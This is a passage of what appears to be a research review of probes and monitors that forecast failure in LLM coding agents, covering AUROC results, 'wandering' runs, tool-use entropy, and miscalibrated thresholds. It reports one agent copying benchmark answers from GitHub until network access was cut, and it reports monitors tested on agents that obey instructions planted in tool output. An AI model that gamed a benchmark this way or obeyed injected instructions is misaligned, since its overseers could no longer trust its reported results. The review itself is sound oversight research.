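For the OpenHands runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, by contrast, predictions stayed near chance up to turn 20. Using the same eight features for the Llama runs moved the Llama curve by at most 0.035, so the features probably don't explain the difference. The researchers also applied EarlyEval, a monitor released by another group, to the OpenHands runs. Its within-task AUROC was below 0.58 even at the end of the run, while its pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

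Model capability may explain part of this contrast. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models, with a rank correlation of −0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.490 and 0.444 for the two strongest. The Llama models also fit this pattern, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

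The values for individual models are rough because LiveClawBench has only 1,000 pairs of a failed and a successful attempt by the same model at the same task, or about 59 per model on average. The models also differ in more than capability, and many of the benchmark's tasks are not about code. Still, the trend is plausible, since a weak agent may fail by repeating commands or producing errors, while a strong one is more likely to submit a neat patch for the wrong problem. If that is right, results from older or smaller agents overstate how early a monitor could warn about current ones.

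### Failure three steps ahead in a household game

Probes have forecast failure much better outside coding. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 for predicting failure three steps ahead, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct playing the household game ALFWorld. The researchers also removed the step number and compared the probe with a predictor based on behaviour, random projections of the activations, and shuffled labels. All three scored far lower than the probe.

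The probe kept a mean AUROC of 0.99 on task types it had not seen in training. It scored 0.88 to 0.91 on two collections made with new random seeds, and 0.88 to 0.90 on about 970 runs from another part of the benchmark. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct in place of Qwen, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98. The lower scores on newly collected runs suggest that the headline figure is partly specific to the original collection, but 0.88 is still high.

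None of the listed controls compares failed and successful attempts at the same task. The probe works on new types of task, so it cannot depend only on recognising familiar ones, but it could still be detecting a general sign of difficulty. The researchers found that the directions for different kinds of failure were very similar (cosines of at least 0.79, where 1 means identical). They interpret this as a single "about-to-fail" signal, but a shared sign of difficulty could produce the same similarity.

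Three steps is also little warning, and an agent that has lost track of its goal may already be acting on the wrong one. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) reports that successful and failed runs begin to diverge at step 3, and the researchers chose that step for an intervention on a Llama-2-7B agent in ScienceWorld, a similar text environment. A live monitor also has to score every step, because the distance to a failure isn't known during the run, and the AUROC at a chosen distance does not give the false-positive rate over a whole run.

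### What each score predicts

The published scores differ so much largely because they measure different things.

| Source | What the score predicts | When the predictor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati | an overwrite by the next command | just before the command | 0.986 |
| *Goal-Drift Probes* | failure in a household game | three steps ahead | 0.989 |
| Silva and colleagues | correctness of the program 25 steps later | steps 1 to 50 | 0.55–0.65 |
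| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, activations | final outcome, within tasks | turns 1 to 10 | 0.51 |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, text and behaviour | final outcome, within tasks | turn 10 | 0.60 |

The two high scores are for predicting events that occur soon after the probe's reading, while the lower scores are for predicting a program or verdict that usually depends on many further decisions. The scores in the last two rows also exclude any advantage a predictor gets from recognising difficult tasks. The comparison by Silva and colleagues does not exclude this advantage. Ruan and colleagues' probes, which detect failure from the first round of a crafting game, have not been tested this way either.

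Finding a mistake after a run has ended is a separate task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had seven small models read finished records of failed multi-agent runs and fitted probes to pick out the step that caused the failure. The probes found the exact step 37 to 48% of the time in records averaging nine steps, and 18 to 29% of the time in records averaging 29 steps. They did better than asking the same models directly. But each probe chooses the highest-scoring step from a complete record of a run already known to have failed, so its accuracy doesn't measure how early it could give a warning.

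The weak early results for coding agents fit the measurements of when runs go wrong. If V's largest drop also came 28% of the way through the median Verified run, it would fall at about step 15 for Laguna-XS.2 and step 11 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The outcome probes took their readings no later than turn 10, when there may not yet have been much to detect in many runs. The comparison is rough because the 28% comes from a different model and from failed runs alone.

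A reading taken later in the run might therefore do better. On the same two models' runs, predictors based on text and behaviour were near chance at the early checkpoints but reached a within-task AUROC of 0.656 on complete runs. A prediction from a complete run comes too late to be a warning, and the score doesn't show when the signal appeared. For Laguna-XS.2, the most useful period to test would be between turn 10 and the first edit, because a probe that worked there could warn the operator before the agent had changed any code. Cim and colleagues place the first edit at a median of step 36 in runs that reach a correct patch.

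## Failures that the probe scores as success

A probe has more information late in a run, but it can still be confidently wrong at the very end. *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026) describes 20 failed coding runs that a probe scored as near-certain successes. In 19 of them, the agent had written a patch but never submitted anything and kept going until its budget ran out, which Vicentino calls "wandering".

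### The 99 runs and the probe

Vicentino, an independent researcher, recorded 99 runs of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Pro, of which 40 succeeded and 59 failed. Posting on LessWrong as caiovicentino, he or she explains that the probe read layer 43 just before a tool call. It used a difference of means over ten activations, apparently the ten that differed most between successes and failures. A high output predicts success, not failure as in the earlier examples.

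Vicentino tested the probe with five-fold cross-validation, fitting it on four fifths of the runs and scoring the remaining fifth each time. The AUROC was 0.934. A failed run counted as wandering if its score stayed above 0.70 and the agent never called the tool that ends a run. Wandering runs made up 34% of the failures (95% interval 22 to 46%) and had a median final score of 1.000.

*Tool-Entropy Collapse* is a self-published working paper, and LessWrong's moderators rejected the post about it. A revision of the paper issued the same day removed the word "breakthrough" and added a warning about the small sample.

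The AUROC and the final scores are hard to reconcile. The 59 failed and 40 successful runs form 2,360 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.934 means that the probe ranked about 2,204 of them correctly. The 39 failures other than the 20 wandering runs could account for at most 1,560 of these, so the wandering runs would have to account for at least 644 of their 800 pairs. But at least ten of the wandering runs ended with a score of about 1.000. If those ten tied with every success, with each tie counting as half a pair, and the probe ranked the other ten perfectly, the total would be 600, which is too few. Either the successful runs scored even closer to 1 than three decimals can show or, more likely, Vicentino computed the AUROC from readings other than the final ones.

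The choice of the ten activations could also have inflated the AUROC. If Vicentino picked them using all 99 runs and only then cross-validated, the test runs had already influenced the probe. The effect can be large. Suppose a layer had 5,000 activations of pure noise. With groups of 40 and 59 runs, the difference between the group means has a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/59) ≈ 0.205 standard deviations. The ten largest of 5,000 chance differences average about 3.4 standard errors, or 0.69 standard deviations. Summing those ten activations separates the groups by 0.69 × √10 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.94 if the scores are normally distributed.

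Real activations are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller than that. Picking the ten separately within each training portion would eliminate it. The post does not specify which procedure Vicentino used, so the 0.934 is weak evidence until someone repeats the test on new runs.

### Was the probe wrong about the code?

The answer depends on what "success" meant, which the post doesn't define either. There are three plausible definitions.

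| Definition of success | The 19 unsubmitted patches | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests, submitted or not | failed the tests | The probe misjudged the code |
| The agent submits a patch that passes | untested | The probe may have judged the code correctly |
| The agent finishes and leaves a patch | untested, like the 40 successes | The probe may detect readiness to finish |

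Finishing a run would be a poor measure of correctness. In *Reference Tables*, which the software company nilenso compiled from SWE-bench Pro runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted a patch in 718 of 730 runs but resolved only 319 tasks.

Vicentino inspected two wandering runs by hand and concluded that the model had internally represented the task as done, but that this had failed to trigger the finishing call. This is possible, since Silva and colleagues could partly decode from a related Qwen model whether the current code passes its tests, so Vicentino's probe might have detected correct patches. But a probe that detects only whether the agent has edited the code would also give high scores to runs that contain a patch.

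Agents often keep going after finishing the real work. Most of the solved Laguna-XS.2 runs that Cim and colleagues measured continued long after the patch was correct. nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* (2026) describes the same behavior in Claude, which finishes its implementation early and then checks it more than necessary. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports overthinking and excessive self-verification in the company's own coding model. A wandering run could be an extreme case of this behavior, with a correct patch already in the repository.

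Running the benchmark's tests on the 19 patches would largely settle the question. If most pass, the probe classified the program correctly and missed only the failure to submit. If most fail, the probe may be detecting the agent's mistaken confidence, and more training data of the same kind might not help.

### Six attempts at a detector

Vicentino looked for other signs of wandering in the agent's text, its activations and its choice of tools. The post gives percentages that correspond to these counts.

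| Detector | Wandering runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text of the finished run | 7 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| 2. Text, as an early warning | 6 of 20 | 6 of 40 |
| 3. Persistent claims of completion | 2 of 20 | 2 of 40 |
| 4. Disagreement between layers | 13 of 20 | 12 of 40 |
| 5. Low tool-use entropy | 11 of 20 | 2 of 40 |
| 6. Stability of the activations | 3 of 20 | 2 of 40 |
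| 1 or 4 | 16 of 20 | 12 of 40 |
| 1 or 5 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 40 |

Successful agents repeated phrases such as "tests pass" more persistently than wandering agents did, contrary to the idea behind the third detector, which was that a stuck agent keeps repeating such phrases. The wandering agents kept using the same tools, running a test, opening a file and running a test again, but worded each turn differently.

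Tool-use entropy measures how varied an agent's choice of tools is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each tool's share of the calls. Suppose that one agent's calls are search, view, view, edit, test, edit, test, submit. View, edit and test each make up a quarter of the calls, and search and submit an eighth each, so H = 3 × (0.25 × 2) + 2 × (0.125 × 3) = 2.25 bits. A second agent's calls are test, view, test, test, view, test, test, test. Three quarters are tests and one quarter are views, so H = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits. The second value is 0.36 times the first. In the Qwen runs, the median entropy of the wandering runs was 0.41 times that of the successful ones.

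Entropy reflects how narrow an agent's choice of tools is, but it ignores the order of the calls, so a loop has the same entropy as any other sequence with the same counts. It also depends on whether the agent submits. If the submit call counts as a tool, the first agent's entropy would fall from 2.25 bits to 1.95 if it had done the same work but never submitted. In a run of 60 calls, one submit call adds only about 0.1 bits. The length of the run matters more. A wandering agent keeps running tests until its budget is gone, and these calls outweigh the more varied ones at the start. A successful agent that tested just as repetitively but submitted sooner would have a higher entropy. Comparing the same number of calls from every run would remove this difference.

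Vicentino recommends combining text and entropy to stop agents automatically. This had a recall of 14 in 20 (exact 95% interval 46 to 88%) and raised 2 false alarms in 40 (0.6 to 17%). True performance is probably worse than reported, because Vicentino compared several designs and combinations on the same 60 runs and picked the best. The 14 runs the combination caught are only 24% of all 59 failures. A stricter entropy threshold reduced false alarms to 1 in 40, but entropy alone then caught ten wandering runs, or five at the strictest setting.

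Timing is another problem, because Vicentino evaluated this detector on finished runs, when it was too late to stop the agent. The combination of text and layer disagreement gives a lead of 15 turns but raises 12 false alarms in 40. Three of its 16 catches also depend on the text detector, which works only after the run.

It may be feasible to use the entropy signal while an agent is still running. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, by Duan, Shieh and colleagues, compares the entropy of an agent's recent actions with a baseline from runs without loops. It reports that the two diverge tens to hundreds of turns before the agent starts repeating itself.

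Many healthy runs also become repetitive. In Aegis' *Tool Distribution Drift in 1,960 Tau-Bench Agent Trajectories*, a detector found an entropy drop of at least 0.43 bits in 39.8% of customer-service runs with eight or more tool calls. In nilenso's coding data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reran checks without an intervening edit an average of 13.3 times per run, compared with 0.3 times for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet resolved 44% of the tasks and Gemini 19%, so an alarm for repeated checking could easily flag the better agent.

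### Tests on other models' runs

Vicentino then computed tool-use entropy on public collections of runs by other models.

| Model | Wandering runs | Successful runs | Entropy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Llama-70b | 1,358 | 488 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 router | 137 | 664 | 0.71 |

The direction is the same in all three, and chance is very unlikely to explain the result in the two larger samples. But GPT-5 is a closed model, so no outside probe could have scored its runs as successes, and "wandering" must be defined by behaviour alone there. The comparison supports the claim that agents that fail this way use fewer kinds of tools. It does not test whether a probe would have missed them, and a ratio of medians gives no recall or false-positive rate.

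The identical ratios for Qwen and Llama may be a coincidence, and the revised version of *Tool-Entropy Collapse* calls for independent replication before anyone treats them as a discovery.

Vicentino excluded a fourth collection, 2,929 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because successful and failed runs used the same tools in the same order. Vicentino's explanation is that the collection's makers had selected the runs for training models. That may be right, but the detector would still be useless on runs like these.

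The signal also disappeared in MALT, a collection of agent runs from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. MALT covers more than 15 families of tasks, including word games and hacking exercises. Mean entropy was 1.459 for runs labelled as giving up and 1.449 for successful ones (p = 0.81). Vicentino suggests that the agents had too few tools for much variety, and that giving up differs from wandering. A wandering agent never stops, whereas one that gives up may stop early. The null result therefore limits the detector's scope but doesn't contradict the results on coding tasks.

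### A run-length confound in the same data

Five days earlier, Vicentino had described another signal from the same 99 runs in *Explore-Consolidate Dynamics in Cross-Probe Coherence Separate Successful and Failed LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026). Several probes score each turn for different behaviours, and "coherence" is the average strength of the correlation between their scores within a moving window of turns. Coherence is high when pairs of scores rise and fall together or move in opposite directions.

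The average coherence of a run separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.677. With 40 successes and 59 failures, a 95% interval would be roughly 0.57 to 0.78. Coherence tended to fall in the first half of a run and rise in the second, and this U-shape was deeper in successful runs.

Vicentino first fitted a single slope to each whole run, but a check planned in advance showed that run length accounted for much of the result. Vicentino then divided each run into halves to remove the effect of length. This puts every run on the same scale, but a fixed window still covers a larger part of a short run than of a long one. A live monitor couldn't use this method because it requires the run's final length. The small p-values (0.0002 and 0.00004) also overstate the evidence, because Vicentino arrived at the U-shape after seeing the first analysis fail.

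The paper reports this history, including five earlier candidate signals that Vicentino withdrew. The history matters for tool-use entropy because entropy was tested on the same 99 runs as the other ideas, and with enough attempts some signal will separate 40 runs from 59 by chance. The confound found here is also the one most likely to affect entropy, because wandering runs always use up their budget.

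### A plain rule for unsubmitted work

The simplest way to detect wandering is to check whether the agent has submitted anything by the end of the run. This check catches all 20 wandering runs by definition, and it raises no false alarms if all 40 successful agents submitted their patches. A detector that works only on finished runs and catches 14 of the 20 is worse than this check, which needs neither activations nor entropy.

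Applied to all failures, however, the rule catches few. nilenso analysed 730 SWE-bench Pro runs for each of four models in the SWE-agent scaffold.

| Model | Failed runs | Never submitted | Share of failures caught | Out of budget, patch still submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 411 | 12 | 3% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 588 | 40 | 7% | 35 |
| GLM 4.5 | 471 | 17 | 4% | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 465 | 107 | 23% | 82 |

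The last column counts runs that reached a limit on cost, time or context but still left a submission for grading. A scaffold that submits the existing patch at the limit would turn many wandering runs into ordinary submissions, and the tests would then show whether the code was right.

Most of the runs without a submission were not wandering. Only 22 of GPT-5's 107 had run out of time or context, and most of the others ended in errors or command timeouts. nilenso reports that about 20% of GPT-5's tool calls failed in this scaffold, so a missing submission can reflect a poor fit between model and tools. Wandering made up a fifth of Vicentino's runs, while only 3 to 14% of runs in nilenso's data exhausted any of these budgets. Wandering may be unusually common with Qwen3.6-27B or with Vicentino's scaffold.

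To give an early warning, the rule needs a deadline, such as flagging any agent that has not submitted by step 80. That deadline would also flag more than half of the solved Laguna-XS.2 runs that Cim and colleagues measured, because those runs were still going at that step.

### The right function with the wrong patch

Most failed runs end with a submission. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined where such runs go wrong, using 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. They compared the files and functions each agent read and edited with those in the developers' patch, and sorted failures by the first stage at which the agent covered less than half of the relevant code.

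In 65 to 69% of their failures with SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models found and edited the right functions but wrote the wrong code. A monitor that tracks whether the agent has reached the right functions would score these runs as promising. A correctness probe would have to detect the error inside the function, and if the model has misunderstood the bug, its activations may not represent the code as wrong.

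This result depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in four programming languages, only 21 to 33% of the same models' failures were of this kind. The agents more often missed the relevant files or functions. Failures that begin with a search in the wrong place may be easier for a monitor to detect.

Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 of the Verified failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. They found that 33% contained faulty logic in the right place. Another 40% fell under "coherence collapse", meaning that the agent lost or damaged its own progress. It comes in two forms:

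- In 266 runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch.
- In 97 runs, an edit shared more than half of its tokens with the developers' patch, and a later edit overwrote or corrupted it.

Of the 97 discarded edits in the second group, five were identical to the developers' patch and another 25 came close. The researchers resubmitted the five identical edits, and all passed the full test suite. They therefore confirmed that the agent had discarded a correct solution in only 5 of the 914 runs. Many of the other edits may never have worked.

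The categories come from rules about overlapping text. A second author labelled 100 of the failures by the same rules and agreed with the main three-way division in 90. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but it doesn't confirm the causes that the category names imply.

Long context does not seem to explain both forms of failure. Repeated unsuccessful editing was more common in longer runs (rank correlation 0.34), but overwriting a nearly correct edit was unrelated to run length (0.001). A monitor based on run length would therefore be unlikely to find the overwritten edits.

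In the five proven cases, a probe for current correctness should give a high score after the good edit and a low one after the bad edit. The high score would be accurate at the time, even though the run later fails, but an operator who stopped checking after seeing it would miss the damage. Outcome labels mark every step of such a run as failed, so using them would train the probe to score the correct version as bad.

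Kim and colleagues suggest saving a version once it passes the existing tests, which would have preserved the five good patches. But the agent doesn't have the hidden tests, and nilenso points out that the existing ones often pass before the agent has changed anything. The scaffold would need other evidence to decide which version to keep.

The models in this study are no longer the strongest. GPT-5 solved 66% of the Verified tasks, whereas Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September. That leaves about 15 failures, which may look quite different from those studied here.

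### Passes that hide bad work

The errors described so far occur in runs labelled as failures. A probe can also give a high score to a run that passes its tests for bad reasons, and an AUROC computed from outcome labels will not count this as a mistake.

Kim and colleagues contrast coherence collapse with the "lucky pass", in which an agent reaches a correct result by incidental means. An agent that tries similar edits until one happens to pass gets the same label as an agent that finds the cause of a bug, fixes it and checks the fix, but its method is less likely to work on the next task. To know whether an agent is working soundly, an operator needs separate labels for its process.

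Leaked answers are another source of these failures. AgentSeal, a self-published audit, searched public code for traces of the solutions and hidden tests from all 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. It found direct overlap in content for 12 tasks. The audit also looked for copies of the reference patch in other repositories and for test code visible in the original pull request. It keeps these measures separate because a public copy does not prove that a particular model trained on or used it.

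High scores on Verified are another reason to suspect that models remember some of the original fixes. A model that solves 97% of the 500 tasks fails only about 15, so it must pass at least about 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's audit found faulty. It can pass some of these by guessing an unstated requirement, but passing so many is easier if it remembers something of the original fix.

Agents can also look up the answer during the run. One agent did this on GitHub before Dan and colleagues blocked its network access, and each task it solved this way received a "passed" label.

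Labels that count copied patches as successes distort both the training and the evaluation of a probe. If runs that fetch the reference patch nearly always pass, the probe can learn to treat fetching it as a sign of success. A better probe that recognised the copying and gave those runs low scores would have a lower AUROC. Researchers could test for this with an open-weight model by running the same tasks with and without network access. If the probe's score mostly reflects the agent's own work, it should be lower on runs where the agent copied a solution to a task it cannot solve unaided.

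## Moving a probe to other tasks, models and settings

Operators usually want to use a probe on runs that differ from its training data. The agent may face new repositories, its scaffold may get new tools, or the developer may release a new version of the model. Five kinds of change need separate tests, and there is much more evidence about some than about others.

| Change | What differs for the probe | Evidence from coding agents |
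|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same benchmark | issue text and code | several studies |
| New benchmark | also task size, languages and tests | one study, two models |
| New scaffold | prompt, tools and how old output is shortened | no known test |
| New reasoning setting | how much the model writes before it acts | no known test |
| New model | the meaning of every activation | generally needs a newly fitted probe |

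### New tasks and kinds of task

Silva and colleagues split their data by task, so their main AUROCs already measure performance on new tasks. But a monitor can score well on new tasks without using any information from the agent's run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on tasks missing from its training data, and it reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.5, so only its estimate of task difficulty carried over to the new tasks.

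A monitor's usefulness may also vary with the kind of task. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) used a probe to detect when a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, was looping, drifting or stuck. If the probe's output passed 0.55, the program added guidance to the model's prompt. The paper tested this on six reasoning tasks, none involving a coding agent, and measured the change in answer quality in standard deviations.

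| Task | Category | Effect of the probe's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | prone to loops | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | prone to loops | −0.82 |
| Nature of consciousness | prone to drift | +0.87 |
| Startup design | prone to drift | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | structured | +0.73 |
| Database choice | structured | 0.00 |

Khan and Khan conclude that guidance helps on tasks prone to loops or drift and has no effect or does harm on structured ones. For the probe, they report an average effect of 0.00 on structured tasks, but the two values in the table average +0.37, close to the +0.44 for tasks prone to drift. The two tasks prone to loops differ from each other far more than any two categories do. With three runs per condition and the model grading its own answers, the experiment can't establish which tasks benefit.

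The probe had only 35 training examples, labelled by the same language model. Its AUROC of 0.84 comes from cross-validation on those examples, and the six test tasks overlap with the training tasks. A second round of data collection produced only three examples of degraded reasoning, too few to compute an AUROC.

### From Verified to Pro and back

Silva and colleagues also applied probes fitted on one benchmark, unchanged, to runs on the other, using the same model and scaffold. These are the AUROCs at the best layer, with the score of a probe fitted on the target benchmark in brackets.

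| Property | Laguna-XS.2, Verified to Pro | Laguna-XS.2, Pro to Verified | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified to Pro | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Pro to Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 0.65 (0.73) | 0.67 (0.73) | 0.77 (0.83) | 0.78 (0.83) |
| Partly correct | 0.65 (0.72) | 0.62 (0.71) | 0.78 (0.84) | 0.77 (0.81) |
| Regression | 0.63 (0.75) | 0.62 (0.68) | 0.75 (0.79) | 0.67 (0.72) |
| Parses or compiles | 0.53 (0.78) | 0.55 (0.57) | 0.56 (0.74) | 0.53 (0.59) |

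On the new benchmark, the Qwen probes for full correctness keep 80 to 86% of their margin over chance, and the Laguna probes keep 62 to 74%. An operator would have to choose the layer before seeing the new benchmark, but using the layer that worked best on the original benchmark lowers the full-correctness scores by at most 0.003.

The probe for whether code parses transfers much worse. On Laguna's Pro runs, it scores 0.78 when fitted on Pro but 0.53 when fitted on Verified. Silva and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in failure rates. More than 92% of the program labels in the Verified runs are "parses", so the probe had few failures to learn from, whereas 43 to 48% of the labels on Pro are failures.

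In the other direction, the probe fitted on Pro scored only 0.55 on Verified. A shortage of failures can't explain this, because Pro gave the probe plenty of broken programs to learn from. The low score fits the earlier guess that the Pro probe detects the programming language. All the Verified tasks are in Python, so language couldn't help a probe tell them apart, and a probe fitted on Verified couldn't have learned to use it. Testing the Pro probe separately on Pro's Python tasks would show whether the guess is right.

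### Why transfer does not rule out difficulty

Silva and colleagues take the transfer of the other probes as confirmation that they read properties of the program. But Verified and Pro are both sets of GitHub issues, and the same signs may mark a hard task in both, such as a vague report or a fix that spans several files. A probe that learned these signs on one benchmark could use them on the other. Difficulty estimates do carry over to some extent, since the formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to other benchmarks reached 0.696 on Pro without using any activations. (That figure also includes differences in ability between agents.)

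A rough calculation shows how well a probe could do by detecting only task difficulty. Cim and colleagues found that Laguna-XS.2 solves 56% of Verified tasks and makes its first edit about 38% of the way through a solved run. The simplifying assumptions are that the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, that all runs are equally long, and that the first edit in each solved run is correct. In 100 runs, the incorrect stretches then add up to the length of 56 × 0.38 ≈ 21 runs on solvable tasks and 44 runs on unsolvable ones. All the correct stretches are on solvable tasks.

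A detector that can tell only whether a task is solvable then ranks a correct position above an incorrect one whenever the incorrect one comes from an unsolvable task, which is the case for 67% of pairs. The other 33% are ties, so its AUROC is 0.67 + 0.33/2, or about 0.84. The transferred Laguna probes score 0.65 and 0.67, about half as far above chance. Real tasks don't divide so neatly into solvable and unsolvable, but difficulty alone could plausibly produce the Laguna result.

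Researchers could use Silva and colleagues' data to run the same check as for the original probes, a within-task AUROC using only positions after the first edit. They could also report what share of the variation in scores lies between tasks. This share was 64 to 82% for the text-based predictors that Shi and Assunção fitted on Verified.

### When the threshold no longer fits

Even a probe that keeps its AUROC on a new benchmark can fail as an alarm, because the operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose that every activation vector in the new setting differs from the old ones by the same vector d, perhaps because the prompt has a new opening. The probe's sum becomes

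w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d.

Every run's sum changes by the same amount, w · d. The order of the runs and the AUROC stay the same, but runs may now fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

For example, a failure probe gives four failed runs the sums 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and four successful runs the sums 0.4, −0.2, −0.7 and −1.1. The operator flags every run with a sum of at least 0.5.

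| Change in every sum | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| +1 | 0.94 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| −1 | 0.94 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Real scores won't all move by exactly the same amount, but thresholds do go wrong in practice. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an agent uses tools whose output may contain planted instructions. The monitors had to predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would carry out such an instruction. Gao set thresholds on 100 cases, aiming for false alarms in at most 10% of new cases. On 75 new cases, a probe raised 14 false alarms (18.7%) and a monitor combining activations with text raised 15 (20.0%).

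The threshold was the fifth-highest of the 100 scores, so about 5% of new cases should have exceeded it if they came from the same distribution as the old ones. Gao calculates that, in that case, chance would produce a false-alarm rate as high as the probe's less than 0.2% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of about three quarters of a standard deviation would raise the expected rate from 5% to 18.7%. A text-only monitor also raised false alarms in 20% of the cases, so the problem isn't limited to monitors that read activations.

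Another of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was too high to be useful on these cases. Thresholds did not fail this way on two collections of single prompts, where Gao's probes stayed below the intended false-positive rates.

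Smaller tests on other kinds of model output show similar drift. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe's threshold let through 10% of positions in one text collection, but 3.8% in answers full of numbers and 12.7% in chat instructions. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for hidden triggers that doesn't use activations. Its normal readings differ between chat, maths, code and summaries, but it still separates triggered inputs from clean ones in all four. The recommended remedy is to keep the detector and recalibrate its threshold on representative data.

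Setting a new threshold takes less data than fitting a new probe, but the required number of successful runs is still considerable. Gao gives the minimum for being 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most α:

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

For α = 5%, m is 59, because if a threshold really flagged more than 5% of successful runs, the chance that 59 such runs would all stay below it would be less than 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. For α = 10%, the minimum is 29. The runs have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task can't count as ten runs. Another of Gao's tests, on web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent cases, so the procedure set no threshold. Verified has enough tasks for this, but a company with a few dozen solved issues in its own repository might not.

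### A new scaffold

Changing the scaffold alters nearly all the text the model reads. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, finds that they differ in their tools, in the loop that decides what the agent does next, and in how they shorten a long conversation. It leaves to future work experiments that vary one of these while keeping the model fixed.

Any of these differences could remove a cue that a probe relies on. For example, Sarfati's first overwrite probe scored barely higher than a prediction from the next tool's name alone, and that cue would disappear in a scaffold where the agent edits files through the shell. Sarfati fitted a new probe for that setting, so nobody knows how well the first one would have worked there.

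No one seems to have published a test of a probe that was fitted to a coding agent in one scaffold and then used in another. Silva and colleagues worked only with mini-swe-agent and say that results under other scaffolds have yet to be demonstrated. A test would be fairly easy to set up, since Cim and colleagues' OpenHands runs cover the same Laguna model and Verified tasks. Someone with the exact tokens of those runs could replay them and apply the existing probes.

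Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied Sunny Dubey's released failure monitor, which isn't an activation probe, to OpenHands runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. Its pooled AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first thirty steps. This result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the scaffold alone.

A company that builds both a model and its scaffold could test probes across versions of its own coding agent. The probe studies by Silva, Esfandyaridoulabi, Sarfati, Vicentino and their colleagues all used open-weight models from other organisations, so they don't show what developers have found with their own agents.

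### More reasoning before the answer

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* tests whether the amount of reasoning affects how well a probe works when it reads the prompt before the model has written anything. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, and the label was whether the most common of its five answers to a maths problem was right. The table compares a linear probe, a nonlinear probe (a neural network with 256 hidden units) and a predictor based on the words of the question. The AUROCs are averages over three benchmarks.

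| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe gets steadily worse as effort rises. At high effort it scores 0.64, while the nonlinear probe scores 0.76. The researchers interpret this gap as a sign that the information is still there but a weighted sum can no longer extract it.

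That gap may depend on very few problems. AIME 2025, one of the three benchmarks, has only 30 problems, and at high effort the model solved 93.3% of them and failed two. If the average counts each benchmark equally, moving one of those failures from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the average by about 0.17, which is more than the gap between the probes.

The researchers also used the probes to predict the model's success rate on 2,975 competition problems, where the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one. As effort went from low to high, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40 for the linear probe and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the nonlinear one. The linear probe's decline therefore looks real, but the recovery with a nonlinear probe does not look dependable.

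The predictor based on the question's words also performed worse, which suggests that failures at high effort depend less on the question. If so, no probe that reads only the prompt could fully recover the lost performance. A probe that reads the run as it develops might, but the study did not test this.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the linear probe had AUROCs of 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 at the three levels, and the nonlinear probe did worse at each. The model failed only about 75 of the 341 test problems, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

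The researchers fitted a separate probe for each level of effort, so these numbers do not measure transfer between levels. A probe fitted at low effort would probably do no better at high effort than one fitted at high effort. It would be sensible for an operator who changes a coding agent's effort setting to measure the AUROC again before relying on the old probe.

### A new or updated model

A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another, even if its weights fit. Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both have 2,048 activations per layer, so a probe trained on one would accept activations from the other. But the models learned their internal representations separately, so the tenth activation in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. Tool-use entropy avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's tool calls.

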